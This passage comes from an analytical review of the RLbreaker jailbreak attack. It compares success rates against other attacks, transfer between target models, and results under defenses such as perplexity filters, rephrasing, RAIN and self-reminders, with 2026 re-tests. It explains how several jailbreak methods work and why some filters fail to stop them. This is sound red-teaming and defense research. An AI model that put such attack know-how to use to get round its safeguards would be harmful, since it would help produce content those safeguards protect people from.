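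Leo Schwinn and colleagues studied such mistakes in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, most of them produced by attacks such as GCG and PAIR. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its description of the labels fits the counts.) On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

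This doesn't mean judges are no better than a coin flip in general. Every reply in the study had already passed one automated judge, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The study also didn't test GPT-4 as a judge. But the remaining replies are the ones that matter for an attack like RLbreaker, which stops at the first positive verdict. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead.

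### Missing error bars

The RLbreaker paper gives no error bars. On the conference checklist, Chen and colleagues answered "NA" to the question about statistical significance and wrote that they "do not conduct such experiments". With about 320 questions, random variation in the choice of questions can't explain the leads of 24 points or more on Llama2-7b-chat, Llama2-70b-chat and Mixtral. The lead over Cipher on GPT-3.5-turbo is less certain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 14 points if the two results are treated as independent samples.

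These calculations leave out differences between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the training. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* reports a 95% interval of 1.8% to 25.6% across five random seeds, even for unmodified requests to Llama-3.2-1B.

### The 2026 re-test

Yoon and colleagues tested RLbreaker again in February 2026 for *TrailBlazer*, on newer models and under stricter rules. Each attack could make at most 50 queries per request, and it succeeded only if GPT-4o gave it a score of 10 out of 10. They trained RLbreaker separately for each target model on 364 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 156.

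| Target | RLbreaker | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | FlipAttack | TrailBlazer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 37.2% | 75.6% | 57.7% | 55.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 98.7% | 84.0% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 51.9% | 69.2% | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 4.5% | 46.8% | 3.2% | 51.9% | 85.3% |

RLbreaker beat PAIR on two models and lost to it on the other two, by 38 and 42 points. In the original paper, RLbreaker beat PAIR on all six models. One likely reason for the difference is that PAIR now had up to 50 queries per request instead of 15, but the target models and the judge had also changed.

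The re-test includes neither GCG nor GPTFuzzer, so it can't confirm or refute RLbreaker's lead over them. It doesn't settle the comparison with AutoDAN either. Yoon and colleagues describe AutoDAN-Turbo as a genetic algorithm, but that description fits the original AutoDAN. AutoDAN-Turbo is a different, later attack, which *Fair ASR* lists with PAIR among the attacks in which a language model directs the search.

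Yoon and colleagues had a reason to make their own method look good, and because they built it on RLbreaker, a weak result for RLbreaker makes their changes look more valuable. But they used the published code with its recommended settings, and scores of 98.7% and 89.7% show that their copy of RLbreaker worked. They also had no obvious reason to favour PAIR. In a second test, on 159 requests from another collection, HarmBench, RLbreaker showed a similar pattern without retraining, scoring 50.3% on Llama, 95.0% on Gemma, 73.6% on Qwen and 5.0% on GPT-oss-20B.

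On Gemma, RLbreaker's successful attacks took an average of 1.6 queries. As on Vicuna-7b in the original test, the first or second rewrite of a saved template was usually enough, so the agent had little to do. On GPT-oss-20B, RLbreaker succeeded on seven of 156 requests.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the GPT-oss-20B result to RLbreaker's lack of memory, arguing that attacks without memory get stuck in repeated refusals. But FlipAttack, which reverses parts of the request and retries the same fixed prompt, also has no memory, and it reached 51.9%. A simpler possibility is that GPT-oss-20B has learned to refuse the kind of role-play template RLbreaker starts from. If so, getting better at choosing among five ways to rewrite the template might not help much.

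## Transfer to other models and results under defenses

RLbreaker trains a separate agent for each target model, and each training run takes many queries. The developer of a commercial model might notice so many harmful requests and block the account. An attacker would therefore gain a lot if an agent trained on one model, such as an open model on their own computer, also worked on others.

### Transfer between models

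Chen and colleagues trained RLbreaker on one model, then used the trained agent and the templates saved during training to attack two others. The agent still searches for jailbreak prompts on each new target by rewriting templates and querying the model.

Because the agent and the templates move together, the test can't show which of them transfers. Separating them would take at least one more run, with the same templates but randomly chosen mutators. These are the success rates as judged by GPT-4:

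| Trained on | Used on | RLbreaker | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | Llama2-7b-chat | 20.0% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7b | Mixtral-8x7B | 54.9% | 18.1% | 30.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Vicuna-7b | 75.0% | 18.8% | 33.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Mixtral-8x7B | 29.4% | 9.1% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Vicuna-7b | 60.9% | 19.1% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
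| Mixtral-8x7B | Llama2-7b-chat | 26.9% | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.3% |

RLbreaker leads in four of the six pairs and trails narrowly in the other two, but the comparison may be uneven. The paper mentions AutoDAN's "prompts generated for Llama2-7b-chat", which suggests that Chen and colleagues sent AutoDAN's finished prompts to the new target. If so, AutoDAN had one attempt per question, while RLbreaker could keep searching.

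Chen and colleagues emphasize that RLbreaker's transferred prompts scored 75.0% on Vicuna-7b, higher than attacks aimed directly at that model. This is true of the three rivals in the table, but RLbreaker beat AutoDAN by only about five questions. GCG, which they left out of this test, scored 85.9% on Vicuna-7b.

The RLbreaker paper argues that the agent trained on Llama 2 transfers well because Llama 2's stronger safety training forces it to learn more sophisticated choices, which then work easily on weaker models. The results on Mixtral contradict this explanation. The agent trained on Vicuna, the weaker model, succeeded on 54.9% of questions, while the agent trained on Llama 2 succeeded on 29.4%.

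A simpler explanation for the 75.0% is that Vicuna is easy to attack. PAIR, which has no agent to train, had a success rate of 67.8% when transferred from Llama 2 to Vicuna and 1.3% in the other direction. AutoDAN did slightly better from Vicuna to Llama 2 than in the other direction in Chen and colleagues' table, although they write that it follows the same pattern as RLbreaker.

RLbreaker scored far higher on Llama 2 and Mixtral with agents and templates from those models than with any transferred from another model. It reached 74.1% on Llama 2 and 100% on Mixtral.

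The 2026 re-test for *TrailBlazer* found much less benefit from training on the target. Each row shows RLbreaker's success rates after training on one model:

| Trained on | Llama 3.2-11B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 37.2% | 89.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2% | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 41.0% | 93.6% | 4.5% |

On Llama 3.2-11B, the agent trained on that model did worst of the three, solving 58 of the 156 requests. The agent trained on Qwen solved 83. Random variation in the choice of requests is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Training may work better on a model that is easier to jailbreak, because it yields more successful templates. Or two training runs on the same model might differ by this much. Yoon and colleagues report only one figure for each pair of training and target models, so the table can't distinguish these explanations.

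The re-test gives little support to the idea that an agent learns better choices from stronger targets. GPT-oss-20B was by far the hardest of the three models to attack, but the agent trained on it did worse on Llama than the one trained on Qwen. Transfer to GPT-oss-20B produced one or two successes, but training on it directly produced only seven, so the low transfer scores are weak evidence about transfer.

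The performance of TrailBlazer's own agent, which remembers earlier attempts, depended more on which model it was trained on. It scored 95.5% on Llama 3.2-11B after training on that model, but 55.8% after training on Qwen, about the same as RLbreaker's score. Neither paper tested transfer to a closed commercial model, the case in which an attacker would benefit most.

### How the original defenses work

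Chen and colleagues also tested RLbreaker against three defenses. The first, rephrasing, is meant to break up the structure of a jailbreak so that the target recognizes the harmful question inside it. In its full form, a model rewrites each prompt before the target answers it. To avoid the extra query, Chen and colleagues instead gave the target a standing instruction to rephrase each prompt and then answer the rephrased version.

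The second defense rejects prompts that don't read like natural text. It uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, to compute the prompt's perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 30 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any prompt that scores above 30.

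The third, RAIN, changes how the target writes its reply. The model evaluates its own partial drafts for harmfulness, and backs up to try a different continuation when a draft scores badly. RAIN needs no extra training, but it requires control over how the model generates text.

| Target | Defense | RLbreaker | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | None | 100.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |
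| Vicuna-7b | Rephrasing | 68.1% | 42.2% | 8.4% |
| Vicuna-7b | Perplexity filter | 86.3% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| Vicuna-7b | RAIN | 75.0% | 51.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | None | 74.1% | 45.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Rephrasing | 49.3% | 20.3% | not reported |
| Llama2-7b-chat | Perplexity filter | 69.1% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | RAIN | 50.3% | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 100.0% | 56.9% | 67.5% |
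| Mixtral-8x7B | Rephrasing | 84.7% | 23.8% | 5.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Perplexity filter | 93.4% | 35.0% | 1.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RAIN | 86.3% | 30.9% | 10.3% |

RLbreaker had the highest success rate in every case. Rephrasing and RAIN each cut its success on Llama 2 by about a third, while the perplexity filter lowered it by only five points.

Fluent prompts pass a perplexity filter because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it. RLbreaker's helper model writes ordinary prose, and the filter averages over the whole prompt, so a long, fluent template can keep perplexity low even when the question is unusual. GCG adds gibberish suffixes, which raise the prompt's perplexity.

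But fluency can't be the whole explanation, because AutoDAN's prompts are also readable and the filter stopped nearly all of them on Llama 2 and Mixtral. AutoDAN's prompts may often score slightly above the threshold of 30, and if so, a looser threshold would let many of them through. Chen and colleagues report results for only one threshold and don't report how many harmless prompts the filter would reject. RLbreaker may also have had more chances to get past the filter. The paper doesn't make clear whether RLbreaker searched with the defenses switched on, but if it did, a rejected prompt would have used up only one attempt.

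### What the original tests left out

The rephrasing test is weaker than the full defense, which rewrites the prompt in a separate step so that the target model never receives the original jailbreak. In the test, the target model processes the entire jailbreak first and may not rephrase it at all.

Chen and colleagues left GCG out of the defense and transfer tests because it "performs poorly", although it had come second to RLbreaker on Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, two of the three target models in these tests. The perplexity filter would probably have stopped GCG, but its results under RAIN and in the transfer test are harder to guess, since its suffixes had transferred well to GPT-3.5 in earlier work.

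The researchers also excluded separate filters that check a model's replies for harmful content, which a commercial service might well use. Their results suggest such a filter could have blocked many of RLbreaker's successes. The harmful-content detector they used for scoring flagged 80.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's replies to RLbreaker's prompts and every reply from both Vicuna models, but only 39.8% of Llama2-7b-chat's. RLbreaker might have found other prompts if the detector had blocked those replies, so these percentages don't estimate how well a filter would work.

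### Defenses on newer models

Yoon and colleagues repeated the perplexity and rephrasing tests on newer models, using the same threshold and the same single-query version of rephrasing. They added a self-reminder, which surrounds the user's prompt with text reminding the model to answer responsibly. These are RLbreaker's success rates:

| Defense | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-oss-20B |
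|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% | 4.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 35.9% | 96.8% | 85.3% | 5.1% |
| Rephrasing | 91.0% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Self-reminder | 35.9% | 39.7% | 25.6% | 1.3% |

The perplexity filter again made little difference. Rephrasing, the most effective defense overall in the original paper, more than doubled RLbreaker's success on Llama 3.2-11B. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the model's rewording removes surface features that would trigger a refusal. Alternatively, the model may treat the standing instruction to answer its own rephrasing as an order to comply. Sending unmodified harmful requests with the same instruction would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The result is also weak evidence about the full defense, in which the target sees only the rewritten prompt.

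The self-reminder, which is only a few lines of text, was the most effective defense on Gemma and Qwen. Chen and colleagues mention it among existing defenses but didn't test it. Memory barely helped TrailBlazer's agent against it on these two models, where the agent scored 40.4% and 27.6%. On Llama 3.2-11B, however, the reminder lowered RLbreaker's success by only about one percentage point. There are no figures for how often this or the other defenses make a model refuse harmless requests.

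*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* covers the kind of filter that the original tests excluded. Mohammedalamen and colleagues used Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, models trained to detect harmful text, to check both the prompts sent to small target models and the replies. The attack's success still rose with training, and ShieldGemma appeared to block more than Llama Guard. The graded reward worked better than the binary one in every combination, probably because an agent that is blocked most of the time rarely receives a binary reward.

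The RLbreaker paper concludes that the attack compromised every defense, but its measure of success can also count harmless replies, so a defense that correctly lets a harmless, on-topic reply through could appear to have failed. The curves also track the agent during training, so they don't show how well it would do on new requests.

### Using the prompts for safety training

As a more lasting defense, Chen and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model to refuse the prompts that RLbreaker finds. They compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a neural network on inputs designed to fool it. They didn't test the defense, and apparently no one has published a test of it that uses RLbreaker's prompts.

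Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested the idea with other prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They ranked prompts by how often each drew harmful answers from a model, then trained the model on the highest-ranked prompts, paired with its own safe answers. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 1–3% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.1% to the same range on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The main drawback was that the models' refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%.

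Adding an equal number of harmless look-alike prompts to the training data lowered refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, but raised attack success by two to six points. With this mixed data, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half cut the remaining attack success by 35–50%. This supports searching for difficult prompts, as RLbreaker does.

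A developer could also use RLbreaker's templates to make harmless fine-tuning examples that look like jailbreaks, by putting an ordinary question in the slot meant for a harmful one. Without such examples, a model might learn to refuse role-play. A fair test would also require training a new agent against the fine-tuned model, since a model that blocks the old prompts may still be vulnerable to new ones.

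### Current frontier models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested four other automated attacks, but not RLbreaker, on three much stronger models from Anthropic, using 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks were PAIR; TAP, which explores a branching tree of prompts and drops weak branches; PAP, which rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique; and h4rm3l, a set of fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

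| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (partial run) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Most attacks failed against all three models. Across TAP and PAP combined, 8.2% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, the newest model, compared with 2.7% against Fable 5. Franco used a different helper model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the gap. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of these attempts. Among TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were closer, at 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1.

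The absolute rates depend on how strict the judging is. When Franco required all five judges to agree, the combined rates for TAP and PAP fell to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1.

RLbreaker would probably do better than h4rm3l's fixed disguises because it rewrites its templates and tries again. But unlike PAIR and TAP, it can't read the target's refusals, and it starts from handwritten templates of a kind that these models have largely learned to resist. Its success rate on them is therefore hard to predict from these results.

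*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers eight open models and no closed ones. Across them, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for unmodified requests to 18.7% under attack. It rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models but fell for three larger ones. Role-play and template attacks, the category closest to RLbreaker, produced the highest share of unsafe replies, at 35.7%.

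MLCommons keeps the names of the attacks in its benchmark secret, so outsiders can't tell whether RLbreaker was among them. The benchmark sends each target fixed prompts and doesn't adapt them to its replies, so at most it could have included prompts that RLbreaker had found on another model. Its automated judge is also unreliable. On a set of human-labelled replies, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. The judge must mark a smaller share of safe replies as unsafe in the benchmark as a whole, because the benchmark reported only 18.7% of all replies as unsafe, but how much smaller is unknown.
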